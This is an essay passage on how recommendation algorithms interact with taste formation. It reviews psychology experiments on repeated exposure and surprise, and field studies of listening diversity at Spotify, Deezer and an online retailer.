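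Nehamas makes a related point about critics in *A Promise of Happiness* (2001), using the example of Michael Fried's enthusiastic review of a show by the painter Hans Hofmann. A reader who knows Fried's taste and can't stand it might sensibly skip the show because he praised it. To use a recommendation well, people need to know something about where it comes from. An essay in UnHerd argues that algorithms take choice out of "the space of reasons" altogether. That overstates the difference between algorithms and friends, because plenty of friends say only "you'll love this", though a friend can explain why if asked.

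Giving users more control would serve their second-order desires, but Brown thinks it would also lead to fewer chance encounters. If Spotify had always asked House what she wanted to hear, she probably wouldn't have asked for a sapphic playlist. He suggests controls that show people how the system has grouped them and let them choose whether to get more of the same. This would keep some chance encounters, but only with things that similar users already like.

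### Choosing a work and judging it

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if one separates choosing a work from judging it, as the table does for some of the cases so far.

| Case | Who chose the work | First-hand experience | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon in the museum | The makers of the tour | Yes | The makers of the tour |
| Kate on a film she hasn't seen | Nobody | No | Kate |
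| Smith on the drive to Wales | Her husband | Yes | Smith |
| Smith rereading *Crime and Punishment* | Smith | Yes | Smith |

Smith had no say over the song in the car, but nobody told her what to think of it. She judged it twice that day and came to opposite conclusions. A listener can respond just as freely to a song that an algorithm picked. Nguyen's argument therefore strongly supports the idea that people should judge songs for themselves, but offers very little support for the idea that they should have to find songs for themselves.

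Riggle and Nehamas also give some support to finding art for oneself. For Riggle, choosing what to care about is one of the abilities people exercise in caring about art. Nehamas hopes that a person's choices will add up to a style of her own, and would judge them partly by whether they made her an individual. One song picked by somebody else harms neither that ability nor her style, but if a service picked every song for forty years, the pattern in her listening would come mostly from the service.

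A supporter of better optimisation could reply that a platform should count these things too. It could reward songs that people go back to, read about and argue over, and leave gaps for them to fill with their own choices. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that no score could take account of such values. But the platform can only give listeners the opportunity to find their own way. If it also told them what to notice and what to conclude, it would be doing the same thing as Brandon's tour.

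It would also have to give them time to think. On the Chinese video platform that ran the sleep campaign, a user's feed held about 400 videos a day. Thinking about each one for a minute would take another six hours and forty minutes.

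## How tastes change, and what surprise contributes

In the case against accurate recommendation, the listener likes Style B a little more each time she hears it. The case for a better optimiser relies more on surprise. If tastes change through repetition, a recommender should play the same few unfamiliar songs many times, but if they change through surprise, it should play many different ones once or twice. The difference matters because a service can give only a limited number of places in the queue to music that people don't yet like.

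### Liking what is familiar

In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. He then asked them to guess how good a meaning each word or character had, and how much they would like each stranger. People generally gave higher ratings to what they had seen more often. Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect, "mere" because people got no reward for looking and learned nothing else about what they saw. Later experiments found the effect even when people couldn't recognise which items they had seen before.

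A common explanation for why people come to like things they encounter often is that the mind handles familiar things more easily, and people experience this ease as liking. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, propose instead that repetition makes a thing stand out from its competitors, so the effect depends on how often people encounter it compared with the alternatives. If they are right, ten Joni Mitchell songs scattered through a year of soul might increase a listener's liking for her less than ten songs heard in a week with little other music.

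Most of this evidence comes from things that people had no opinion about beforehand, such as polygons. People can dislike a work of art from the start, and early experiments with abstract paintings gave conflicting results. Cutting (2003) describes a 1972 experiment by Brickman and colleagues in which the effect of exposure depended on whether people's first response to a painting was favourable. Mrkva and Van Boven also found that relative exposure made people's judgements more extreme and their emotions more intense, which suggests that repeating a song somebody already dislikes would make them dislike it more. If Zadie Smith had heard Mitchell's songs ten more times in the week she first heard them, she might have disliked them more.

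### The rise and the fall

People get sick of songs, although Zajonc's effect has no obvious stopping point. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist working at about the same time, had a theory that allowed for this, in which people enjoy moderate stimulation and dislike too little or too much. A new and complicated piece is too stimulating. Repetition makes it less novel, so it becomes comfortable and eventually dull. Liking therefore rises and then falls as the number of hearings increases, following the inverted U that Knight built into his model of streaming.

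The theory also predicts that repeated exposure will affect the appeal of simple and complicated works differently. A nursery rhyme may be at or past its peak appeal on the first hearing. A dense piece of jazz is too stimulating at first, so its appeal should grow for longer.

Chmiel and Schubert (2017) reviewed 57 studies of musical preference and judged that 50 fitted the inverted U. This is less decisive than it sounds, because results fit the curve whether listeners like a piece more and more during a study (the left half) or less and less (the right half). Few results could contradict the theory unless the researchers had predicted where on the curve their listeners would start.

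Madison and Schiölde (2017) ran a more demanding test in *Repeated listening increases the liking for music regardless of its complexity*. Experts sorted 40 unfamiliar pieces into four levels of complexity, and people then listened to each piece 28 times over about four weeks. Liking rose steadily at every level, with no sign of a fall. Familiarity with similar music was the best predictor of how much people liked a piece.

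This is encouraging for anyone hoping to acquire a taste, but it counts against Berlyne's theory, which implies that the simplest pieces should have gone stale first. It doesn't rule out a later fall in liking. Someone who plays a hit once a day hears it 28 times in four weeks and 365 times in a year. The 28 hearings were also part of an experiment, and people may tire of a song sooner when they can't avoid it.

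### Impressionists in the lecture hall

James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, wanted to know whether mere exposure helps keep famous paintings famous. He took 66 works from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a wealthy painter who bought his Impressionist friends' pictures, and paired each with a similar work by the same artist. He and an assistant then searched Cornell's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 works in 980 books.

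When Cutting showed students the pairs, they preferred the more often reproduced picture nearly 60 per cent of the time, though in the first study they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures. Children aged six to nine, who had seen far less Impressionist art, chose the more often reproduced picture 51 per cent of the time, no different from chance.

Several of Cutting's colleagues objected that publishers may reproduce the better paintings more often, and that adults may be better than children at telling which those are. So Cutting tried to reverse the preference. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed a class a dozen or so slides for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the rarer picture of each pair appeared four times and the more common one once. At the end, 116 students chose between the pictures in 51 pairs. They picked the more common one 48 per cent of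 the time, compared with 57 per cent in an earlier class that hadn't seen the slides.

Six extra seconds of looking, spread over a term, eliminated the advantage of the better-known paintings. If the students had been judging quality alone, the slides should have made no difference. But Cutting compared them with a different class from two years earlier, and the difference was fewer than five choices in 51. Each choice was also between two paintings of the same kind of subject by the same artist. The experiment therefore showed that exposure can affect a choice between similar paintings, but not that it can make someone who finds Impressionism bland come to admire it.

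### Thomas Kinkade in the lecture hall

If exposure alone were responsible, it should work for bad paintings too. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) tested this in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*. They chose two painters with similar subjects and colours: John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose glowing cottages one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to the press release *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some of the paintings more often than others during seven weeks of classes, then scored each of 60 images out of ten.

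The more often the students had seen a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it. The release reports no significant change for the Millais paintings, but in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, says the students liked them more after exposure. The release's account is safer because it distinguishes significant changes from insignificant ones.

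Meskin compares the Kinkades to badly made beer. The first sip may seem all right, but after a few drinks the faults are plain. On this reading, repetition gives people time to notice a work's merits and faults, and whether they like it more depends on what they find. Cutting's results could fit this too, because all his painters were good, so students who looked longer at a lesser-known Monet had merits to notice.

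Other explanations are possible. Berlyne could say that people tire of simple pictures sooner. Brickman's result suggests that the students may have disliked the Kinkades from the start and that exposure strengthened their dislike. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used only one painter on each side.

Meskin and colleagues also propose, as a rough test, that art is bad if people like it less the more they see it. They give the example of Armen Eloyan, whose crude, cartoonish paintings they considered using as bad art in a follow-up study but dropped when the paintings grew on them. This is a problematic way to choose materials. If researchers discard every supposedly bad artist whose work grows on them, they keep only those whose work doesn't, and the next experiment will tend to confirm the rule whether or not it is true.

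The difference between Cutting and Meskin matters a great deal for recommenders. If mere exposure alone determined what people like, a platform could teach them to like almost anything by repeating it, and the worry about steering would be much more serious. If repetition mostly helps people see how good or bad a work is, a platform that kept playing weak material would eventually put them off. The Kinkade result gives some support to the second possibility, though seven weeks of landscapes is limited evidence for a general law.

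### Pleasure now and learning for later

Aenne Brielmann and Peter Dayan (2022) offer a way of putting repetition and surprise into one equation, in *A computational model of aesthetic value*. They suppose that a person carries a rough statistical picture of what the world looks and sounds like, and updates it with each new experience. The value of an experience has two parts:

A(t) = w_r × r(t) + w_V × ΔV(t)

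Here r(t) is the immediate reward, which is higher the better the thing fits the person's current picture. ΔV(t) is the change in expected future reward, which is positive if the experience has prepared her to take in what she will probably meet later. The weights w_r and w_V set how much each term matters to her. Familiar work has a high r(t), while work that teaches her something has a high ΔV(t).

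A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. Music lies on a line, with soul at 0 and Joni Mitchell at 4, and a listener's picture of music starts at 0. Her immediate reward from a song is 10 minus the squared distance between the song and her picture. Each time she hears a song, her picture moves halfway towards it. She expects to hear a lot of music like Mitchell's in future, so her expected future reward is 10 minus the squared distance between her picture and 4.

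| What she hears | Immediate reward | Change in expected future reward | Value, equal weights | Value, learning counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, first time | −6 | +12 | 6 | 18 |
| Mitchell, second time | 6 | +3 | 9 | 12 |
| Mitchell, third time | 9 | +0.75 | 9.75 | 10.5 |
| A soul song instead of the first Mitchell | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With equal weights, the listener likes Mitchell a little more at each hearing, as in Zajonc's experiments, though at first she still prefers the soul song. If learning counts double, she enjoys Mitchell most at the first hearing, and her enjoyment then declines towards 10. Two people who differ only in how much they enjoy learning can therefore respond in opposite ways to the same songs in the same order.

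The music she expects to hear in the future matters even more. Suppose she expects to hear only soul for the rest of her life. The first Mitchell song then moves her picture of music away from what she expects to hear, and her expected future reward drops from 10 to 6. For the listener who counts learning double, the value of that song falls from 18 to −14. Brielmann and Dayan weren't writing about streaming, but their model implies that a feed could make unfamiliar music less enjoyable just by convincing people that they will never hear it again.

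Surprise has value in this model only when the person can learn something from it that she will use. A burst of static would surprise anybody, but it prepares the listener only for more static.

In simulations, a simple version of the model reproduced published findings on exposure, complexity and symmetry. This is encouraging but not a very strict test, because weights that can produce either a rise or a fall will fit many results after the event. Measuring a person's weights with one set of pictures and then predicting how she responds to another would be stronger evidence. The model also ties most of the value to how well people process things, and it does not account for Smith's husband or the abbey.

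### What surprises people in a chord

Researchers can measure surprise unusually precisely in music, because they can estimate how likely each chord is, given the chords before it. Vincent Cheung and colleagues (2019) trained a statistical model on the chords of 745 American hit songs. They removed the words and tunes from some of these songs and had 39 people rate their pleasure as they listened to the chords.

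They used two measures from information theory, surprise and uncertainty. The surprise of a chord is −log₂(p), where p is its probability, so a chord with a probability of 10 per cent has a surprise of 3.3 bits. Uncertainty is the average surprise a listener can expect before the chord arrives. If one chord has a 90 per cent chance and another has 10 per cent, the uncertainty is only about 0.5 bits, because the listener can be fairly sure which chord is coming. It is about 1.9 bits if one chord has a 40 per cent chance and three others have 20 per cent each.

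Predicting pleasure required both measures. People enjoyed a surprising chord when they had been fairly sure what was coming, but preferred one that wasn't very surprising when they had been unsure. In the examples above, that would mean the 10 per cent chord in the first case and the 40 per cent chord in the second. The researchers also scanned the brains of 40 other people and found that activity in areas involved in emotion, memory and hearing followed the same pattern.

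No one's taste changed in this experiment. The listeners had grown up around Western pop, so they already had expectations that a surprising chord could upset. Someone new to a style doesn't have those expectations. Cheung and colleagues didn't test whether their finding carries over from single chords to whole styles. If it does, a newcomer should at first prefer the more predictable examples of a style. Repeated listening would then make its surprises enjoyable by teaching her what normally happens.

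### An hour of electronic music

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two recipes is an experiment on electronic music. For a 12-week study, *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who listened to music for more than an hour a day but seldom to electronic music. The participants only filled in a questionnaire during the first four weeks, then listened to a three-minute mix every weekday for the next four. The last four weeks had no listening sessions and ended with another questionnaire.

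Half the participants heard a different kind of electronic music in each of the 20 sessions, including ambient, chill-out and electroacoustic music. The other half heard only trance, a fast, energetic dance style. Each mix joined four similar excerpts, so the variety came between days rather than within them. After each session, participants rated the music and could open a playlist of the full tracks, but they got no pay for time spent on the playlist.

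Porcaro and colleagues analysed answers from 45 people in the varied group and 49 in the trance group. The varied group liked its sessions somewhat less, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.10). Its members were more curious, however. After a typical session, 15 of them opened the playlist, compared with 9 in the trance group, and this difference was very unlikely to be chance. Some of them opened the playlists of the sessions their group had disliked most, including the electroacoustic one. Some people in the trance group enjoyed a session but didn't look further.

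A system that learned from ratings would therefore have favored trance, and one that learned from playlist visits would have favored variety. Neither ratings nor visits measure a change of taste. Opening a playlist shows that someone wants to know more, but that interest may or may not develop into an acquired taste.

Participants said whether they would be open to an hour of electronic music once a month, every two weeks, once a week, twice a week and every day, and each yes scored a point. Openness rose slightly between the start and the end of the listening sessions (p = 0.05), but four weeks later the rise was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). The median score was 4 out of 5 at every stage, so the typical participant was already willing to hear the music twice a week, and scores had little room to rise.

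Porcaro and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups at the end (p = 0.73), or in how far they had changed, although the share of people scoring 3 or more rose from 73 to 86 per cent in the varied group and from 76 to 82 per cent in the trance group. These increases are also less impressive as head counts. The two groups together had 24 less open people (those scoring below 3) out of 94 at the start and 14 out of 86 at the end, and some of the eight who were missing by then may have lost interest.

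Other results were mixed. In both groups, scores moved slightly towards neutral on a reaction-time test of how readily people linked the names of electronic genres with pleasant or unpleasant words. In a survey at the end, people rated their liking for electronic music at 3.7 out of 5 and recalled it as 3.1 before the study. But they gave both ratings after 12 weeks in a study about electronic music, and may have remembered a bigger change than there was.

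Variety had a clearer effect on what people believed about the genre. The varied group's agreement that electronic music has many sub-styles rose from 3.0 to 4.2, while the trance group's rose from 3.2 to 3.9. At the start, 79 per cent of the varied group disagreed that electronic tracks mostly use acoustic instruments, but by the end of the sessions only about half did. The trance group also learned from what it heard, and the proportion who thought electronic music suitable for running rose from 62 to 76 per cent.

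Every group in the experiment heard electronic music, so it can't show how much openness would have risen just from answering the same questions six times. Participants also listened for only an hour in total, over 20 three-minute sessions, and fans of almost any genre would say that isn't enough. The varied group spent only three minutes on each style. The trance group came closer to real repetition, but it heard the same style repeatedly rather than the same tracks.

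### Hearing the differences

Interviews suggest why variety within a genre might help even if it doesn't raise ratings immediately. *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) reports on interviews in which 14 participants from an earlier study discussed the recommendations they received. One had thought classical music was boring and all much the same until some recommendations introduced different styles. Another had never liked EDM, the mainstream kind of electronic dance music, but started to notice differences between the tracks an algorithm suggested and ended up listening to it more often.

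In both descriptions, someone learns to tell things apart, as Nguyen did with his dinners. A person to whom all opera sounds the same can't prefer one aria to another, and so has nothing to look forward to. Hearing several different arias might teach her the differences faster than hearing the same one ten times.

These are memories, and the interviewers had asked for examples of recommendations that changed people's minds, so we can't tell from them how common such changes are. They do count against the claim that recommenders never change people's minds. Other participants didn't want the risk. One called some genres "definitely awful" and refused to be exposed to them. The same person said that the only way to hear something radically new is to be stuck with a playlist that you can't change. Smith was in roughly that position in the car.

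### Visits that students did not choose

Almost everyone in the music studies had signed up to listen. Researchers got a rare chance to study people who hadn't when Crystal Bridges Museum of American Art opened in Bentonville, Arkansas, in 2011. The museum offered free tours to school groups, and far more applied than it could take, so Brian Kisida, Jay Greene and Daniel Bowen arranged a lottery to decide who went first. They then surveyed nearly 11,000 students, some of whom had been on the tour while others were still waiting. Teachers had applied on the students' behalf, so chance rather than interest in art determined which group a student was in.

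A few weeks after the tour, on average, the students who had gone were slightly more interested in visiting art museums. The difference was 8 per cent of a standard deviation overall, but 22 per cent among students from rural areas, who had probably had fewer chances to visit museums.

It is easy to say that one would like to visit museums, so the researchers also tested whether students would come back. They gave students coupons for free family entry to a special exhibition, valid for up to six months and coded by group. Students who had been on the tour received 49 per cent of the coupons, but their families made up 58 per cent of the visitors who used one. That is about 44 per cent more visitors per coupon than from the families of students still waiting for a tour, even though the touring students had just seen the museum.

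This is the best evidence so far that an encounter people didn't choose can change what they go on to do. It is better evidence than a record of clicks, because a family has to give up an afternoon to use a coupon. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing art. The students went with their class, and a guide got them to talk about a few paintings. They also learned where the museum was and that people like them were welcome there, which may have mattered as much as any picture. The coupons don't show whether anybody came to love a painting they had disliked. A guided visit also takes far more time and effort than showing someone an item in a feed.

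### Taste and age

Experiments of a few weeks or months can't show how taste changes over a lifetime. Listening records cover longer periods but are weaker evidence about causes. In *Soundtracks of Our Lives*, Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues (2025) used data from Last.fm, which logs what its members play elsewhere. According to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*, the data covered 542 million plays over 15 years by more than 40,000 people who had given their age.

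Teenagers listened mostly to the popular music of the moment. As people moved into adulthood they explored more artists and genres, and later their range narrowed again. Older listeners still played some new music but kept going back to the songs of their youth. Tastes also became more individual with age, so a 60-year-old had more trouble than a teenager finding favourites in common with friends.

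The data don't quite show that people stop acquiring tastes in middle age. They cover fifteen years, which is long for a study of this kind but only part of a life, so comparing 20-year-olds with 65-year-olds means comparing people born decades apart, who grew up with different music and different ways of getting it. People who join a service to log their listening are also unusual, perhaps especially at 65. A narrower range can also hide a change of taste, as when someone gives up chart music for Bulgarian choral music at 50.

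Alan Said, one of the researchers, thinks that services should recommend differently by age, with more nostalgia and closer tailoring for older listeners. This would serve older people well if they play old songs because they love them. But if some play them because nobody has played them anything else lately, the advice would be self-confirming, like the forecasts of Knight's curator. Smith came to love Mitchell in her thirties, when a service following the average pattern might already have been preparing to recommend the hits of her adolescence.

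### How long a change takes

Six extra seconds of exposure shifted a choice between two similar paintings, and hearing unfamiliar pieces 28 times in a month made people like them more. So repetition can increase liking within weeks when people start out neutral or mildly curious. There is much less evidence that it can turn dislike into love. The Kinkade experiment and Brickman's paintings suggest that repetition can also make dislike worse, and no experiment covered here followed people who hated a kind of music until they either came to like it or stopped listening.

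Surprise seems to matter mostly at two points. At the start, variety can make people curious enough to look further, as it did with the electronic playlists. Later, once people know a style well enough to have expectations, surprise becomes part of what they enjoy in it. Between those points, a listener probably needs a stretch of fairly predictable repetition. The first few hearings of style B fall in this stretch, and this is when a curator that judges by enjoyment is most likely to give up on the style. No one has tested the whole sequence, and the varied group's sessions covered only the beginning.

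No one knows how long the middle stretch lasts. Cutting tested his students at most 12 weeks after they saw a slide, Porcaro and colleagues stopped four weeks after the last session, and the museum coupons expired after six months. Smith took thirteen years to come round to Mitchell, so researchers who followed her for only the first six months would have recorded a failure.

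## Whether recommendation has narrowed what people hear and watch

Most field research on recommenders has measured how diverse people's consumption is, because a taste can take years to form while a platform can record a play within seconds. If recommenders remove unfamiliar work from the feed, as feared, their users should hear and watch a narrower range of things. The findings conflict, partly because researchers have compared recommenders with different alternatives and measured different kinds of diversity.

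### Individual and aggregate diversity

Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, and aggregate diversity is how varied consumption is across all users. One can rise while the other falls. In the invented example below, four listeners each play ten songs, either from a shared chart playlist or from personalised playlists.

| | Chart playlist | Personalised playlists |
|---|---|---|
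| Listener 1 | 5 soul, 5 jazz | 10 soul |
| Listener 2 | 5 soul, 5 jazz | 10 jazz |
| Listener 3 | 5 soul, 5 jazz | 10 folk |
| Listener 4 | 5 soul, 5 jazz | 10 metal |
| Kinds of music per listener | 2 | 1 |
| Kinds of music across the group | 2 | 4 |

Moving from the chart to the personalised playlists halves individual diversity and doubles aggregate diversity. The reverse can happen too. If four specialists all took up the same two kinds of music, each would hear more variety and the group would hear less.

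Individual diversity matters more for changes of taste, because a listener can only come to like music she hears. Somebody else listening to folk doesn't expose Listener 1 to it, unless the two are friends and may share music.

Counting kinds of music is crude, since it treats nine soul songs and one jazz song like five of each. Many researchers use Shannon entropy instead:

Entropy = −Σ s × ln(s)

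Here s is the share of plays that goes to each kind, and the sum is over all kinds. If ten plays are split between two kinds, the entropy is 0.69 for five of each, 0.33 for nine and one, and 0 when all ten are of one kind. The Gini coefficient, another common measure, rises rather than falls as plays become more concentrated. It is 0 when every item gets the same number of plays and close to 1 when one item gets nearly all of them.

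### The Spotify podcast experiment

In the spring of 2019, Spotify was trying to interest its music subscribers in podcasts. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed an experiment on 852,937 of these subscribers in seventeen countries, none of whom had ever played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, they all saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. A neural network chose the podcasts for about half of them, using their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

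Personalisation raised the number of people who played a podcast by 36 per cent and the number of plays per user by 29 per cent. Among those who played at least one, individual diversity, measured as entropy across Spotify's thirteen podcast categories, was 11.5 per cent lower in the personalised group. Aggregate diversity was 6 per cent higher. This is the same pattern as in the table, but much weaker.

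The two groups of podcast listeners weren't directly comparable, because personalisation attracted some people who would otherwise have played nothing, and they may have had narrower interests to begin with. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast under either system, and found almost the same fall in individual diversity, 11.3 per cent. These people also played slightly fewer podcasts with personalisation than they would have without it, so the whole increase in listening came from newcomers.

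The newcomers' listening may not have narrowed. Someone who plays no podcasts has an entropy of zero, and when Holtz and colleagues included these people, personalisation raised average individual diversity by 21 per cent. They had good reason to focus on people who listened, because otherwise growth in the number of listeners would obscure changes in what each one hears. But for a subscriber who had only used Spotify for music, a first podcast about true crime adds variety.

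Measured diversity also depends on how many category labels a podcast's makers choose to give it. A play of a podcast with four labels counts as a quarter of a play in each category, so one episode of *World's Best Parents*, which has four labels, gives a listener an entropy of 1.39, while one episode of a podcast with a single label gives her 0. Holtz and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the measured narrowing came from people choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

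The personalised shelf also affected listening in other parts of the app. Plays rose by 56 per cent from the home screen and by 10 per cent from everywhere else, such as search and the user's own library. Individual diversity was 17.7 per cent lower on the home screen and 3.3 per cent lower elsewhere. Aggregate diversity rose by 14 per cent on the home screen but didn't change significantly elsewhere.

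Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalised recommendations may therefore affect people's preferences, but there is a simpler explanation. The shelf disappeared once a user had played or followed a podcast, so many who wanted another episode probably found it through search or their library. Those plays would count as spill-over even if nobody's taste had changed.

The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared, which supports the simpler explanation. If two weeks of personalised recommendations had changed what people liked, some difference should have lasted. However, Spotify also changed how often it displayed podcasts on the home screen in those months. The experiment can't show what years of personalisation would do.

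### An online shop with and without recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found nearly the opposite pattern at a large North American online retailer. Their randomised experiment covered 1.1 million users and 82,290 products. Some shoppers saw no recommendations, some saw suggestions of the kind "customers who bought this also bought", and some saw a version based on what customers had viewed. Both versions use collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers chose and needs no information about the products themselves.

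The recommendations concentrated sales on fewer products, particularly when they were based on purchases rather than views. In some cases, though, individual shoppers bought a wider range. The recommendations led people to new kinds of products, but similar people were led to the same ones.

Hosanagar had helped to predict this in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), a theoretical study with Daniel Fleder. The study showed that recommenders can introduce each person to new products and still make popular products more popular. A collaborative filter learns from past sales, so it has little basis for recommending a product that hardly anyone has bought.

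Obscure products sold more at the retailer with recommendations than without, but popular products gained more. In a hypothetical example, if sales of obscure products rose from 10 to 12 while sales of popular ones rose from 90 to 138, obscure products would sell a fifth more but fall from 10 to 8 per cent of the market. A record label might worry about its market share, but the number of sales is probably more important for changes of taste, because a person who discovers an obscure record can come to love it however many other people are buying the hits.

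### Why the two experiments disagree

The comparison groups explain much of the difference between the two results. Spotify's control group chose from lists of popular podcasts, which were identical for everyone of the same age group, gender and country. Almost any personalised list would make their listening less alike. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations and had to search and browse. The results could both be right if a recommender produces more aggregate diversity than a chart but less than people produce when left alone. Neither experiment compared a recommender with friends, critics or radio.

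The measures of aggregate diversity also differ. Lee and Hosanagar used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly sales were spread across products. Holtz and colleagues compared each listener's mix of categories with the average mix, which gives a higher score when listeners differ more. If all four listeners in the table played every kind of music equally, the group's plays would be perfectly even, but the group would score zero on Holtz and colleagues' measure because every listener would have the same mix.

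The medium probably matters too. A shopper who has bought a kettle rarely needs another the next day, while a podcast listener may want the next episode of the same show. But personalisation has also narrowed individual choice outside podcasts. In a 2019 experiment by Claussen and others on a different website, cited by Holtz and colleagues, it reduced individual diversity even in sections that were the same for everyone.

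The effect on diversity can also depend on the algorithm. Researchers have often run simulations with data from MovieLens, a film recommendation service, and Lee and Hosanagar list three such studies that reached different conclusions. Hinz and Eckert (2010) found that recommenders increased the consumption of niche films. Wu and others (2011) found that collaborative filtering reduced aggregate diversity, while systems that matched films by their content increased it. Jannach and others (2013) also found that the effect varied with the algorithm. There may be no general answer to how recommendation affects diversity, even for one medium.

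*Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2026), a paper on Spotify and the music industry, describes a field experiment on MovieLens that Aridor and colleagues reported in 2023. Recommendations made people watch more than exposure to the films alone could explain, and they led people to look for further information. That could help widen tastes, but the results don't show that the films differed much from what those people already liked.

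### What joining Spotify did

The largest increase in variety in this research came from a change in price. *Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) used data from a service that logged its members' listening on many platforms. It compared 448 people who started using Spotify in 2014 or 2015 with 448 similar people who didn't. In the first two weeks, the new Spotify users heard 62 per cent more artists a week than they would have otherwise. After six months or more, they still heard 32 per cent more artists and 22 per cent more genres. The 100 most popular artists took up a smaller share of their listening, especially at first.

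An unfamiliar album used to cost money, while an extra song on Spotify costs nothing. People who had heard the least variety before joining generally increased their discovery of new artists the most, which suggests that price had limited what they listened to. Datta and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of price from that of recommendations. But their results held when they left out the last weeks of data, around the time Spotify improved its recommendations, so those improvements can't explain much of the increase.

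People in the comparison chose whether to join, and some may have joined because they had already become more curious about music, which would exaggerate the effect. To check for this, Datta and colleagues compared people who joined early with people who joined later, and got similar results. The sample was mostly male, with a median age of 22, an age at which people tend to explore more music anyway.

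Joining Spotify also made people less likely to return to artists they had just discovered. Before joining, they played about 60 per cent of new artists more than once, and six months after joining that share was four percentage points lower. But their favourite new songs did better than before relative to their overall favourites. People seem to have tried more music, dropped more of it and kept songs they liked better.

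This is a good way to discover tastes but could be a poor way to acquire them. Someone who has paid for a difficult album has a reason to give it another chance, while someone streaming it loses no money by moving on. People would probably drop music that takes time to like, such as style B, though records of plays can't show whether this happened.

Hearing more music can also make people's listening more alike. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) compared pairs of listeners around the time they joined Spotify and found that their listening overlapped more afterwards, partly because they heard more music. If two people each pick 10 artists at random from 100, they will share one on average, but if they each pick 20, they will share four. After adjusting for how much more people heard, the study found that joining Spotify made their listening less similar.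 MSI's *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, a research summary, reports that streaming expands people's listening but leaves aggregate diversity largely unchanged.

### Fewer kinds of song, but more songs

A recommender can also affect which songs are available. Schnidman built a model of the music business using 160 million Spotify listening sessions from the summer of 2018 and the service's daily charts. He estimated that people were more likely to listen to longer songs, while the recommender was more likely to suggest shorter ones. Record labels took account of both and released shorter songs.

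Schnidman then calculated what would happen if Spotify chose its recommendations differently. If it recommended songs at random, labels would release fewer songs because each would earn less, and songs would be eight seconds longer on average. Listeners would be about 2 per cent worse off. If it recommended the most popular songs to everyone, they would be about 5 per cent worse off. He concludes that recommenders have reduced the overall variety of music but increased the number of songs and made listeners better off.

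These estimates depend on the preferences that listeners showed in three months of 2018. A listener who was happy with one style, and had never heard enough of another to like it, would count as well served. The Netflix experiment that moved plays away from superstar titles has a similar limitation. Both findings are evidence that personalised recommendations serve people's current tastes better than recommendations based on popularity, which even critics of personalisation tend to accept.

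### Listeners who choose for themselves

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied a much larger group of more than 100 million users, who played songs about 70 billion times in July 2019. They wanted a measure that accounted for how different the songs were, because on most measures a person who alternates between two Beatles songs is as diverse as one who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

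To fix this, they used hundreds of millions of playlists to build a map that places songs close together if they often appear on the same playlists. A listener's centre is the average position of everything she plays. The closer her songs are to that centre, the higher her score and the narrower her listening. Two Beatles songs would score close to 1, the narrowest possible, while two songs at right angles to each other on the map would score 0.71.

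The songs that people chose for themselves were typically much more diverse than the songs Spotify chose for them. People whose listening became more diverse over time tended to shift from Spotify's choices to their own. Among people who played similar numbers of songs, those with diverse tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service. Nobody has established that diverse listening causes people to stay, but if it does, platforms have a commercial reason to encourage it.

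Recommendations may have been holding these listeners back, but at least two other explanations fit the data. A friend might introduce someone to Bulgarian choral music, after which she searches for more of it. Her listening then becomes more diverse and less algorithmic, although the recommender has neither helped nor hindered her. Or the recommender might play her the first Bulgarian song. If she likes it and looks up the choir's albums, Anderson and colleagues would count those plays as her own choices, so a successful recommendation would look like a move away from recommendations.

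People may also use algorithmic and self-chosen listening for different purposes, such as a steady playlist for work and their own choices in the evening. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people at random to more or less algorithmic listening and follow them for a long time. Anderson and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on a different question and found that ranking songs by relevance worked for all listeners and mattered more to those with narrow tastes.

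A smaller study of Deezer, a French streaming service, reached a different result. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) examined a year of listening by 8,639 subscribers. They separated plays by whether an algorithm, Deezer's editors or the users themselves had chosen the song. Users' own choices made up 79 per cent of plays. The users who relied most on their own choices were the most repetitive. They treated the service more like a record collection and kept playing what they had saved.

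The algorithm also tended to recommend stars less, supplying 9 per cent of the plays of the 73 most popular artists, compared with 15 to 18 per cent for less popular ones. Deezer's editors favoured popular artists, much as mainstream radio does. People tended to repeat music in the way of listening they used most and explore through the others, so a heavy user of algorithmic playlists heard more variety from the editors. Villermet and colleagues conclude that no single answer holds for everyone and suggest the term "filter niches" instead of "filter bubbles".

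Their measure of diversity is very different from the one used at Spotify. They divided the number of different songs by the number of plays, so people who repeated songs less scored higher. The invented listeners below each play 100 songs.

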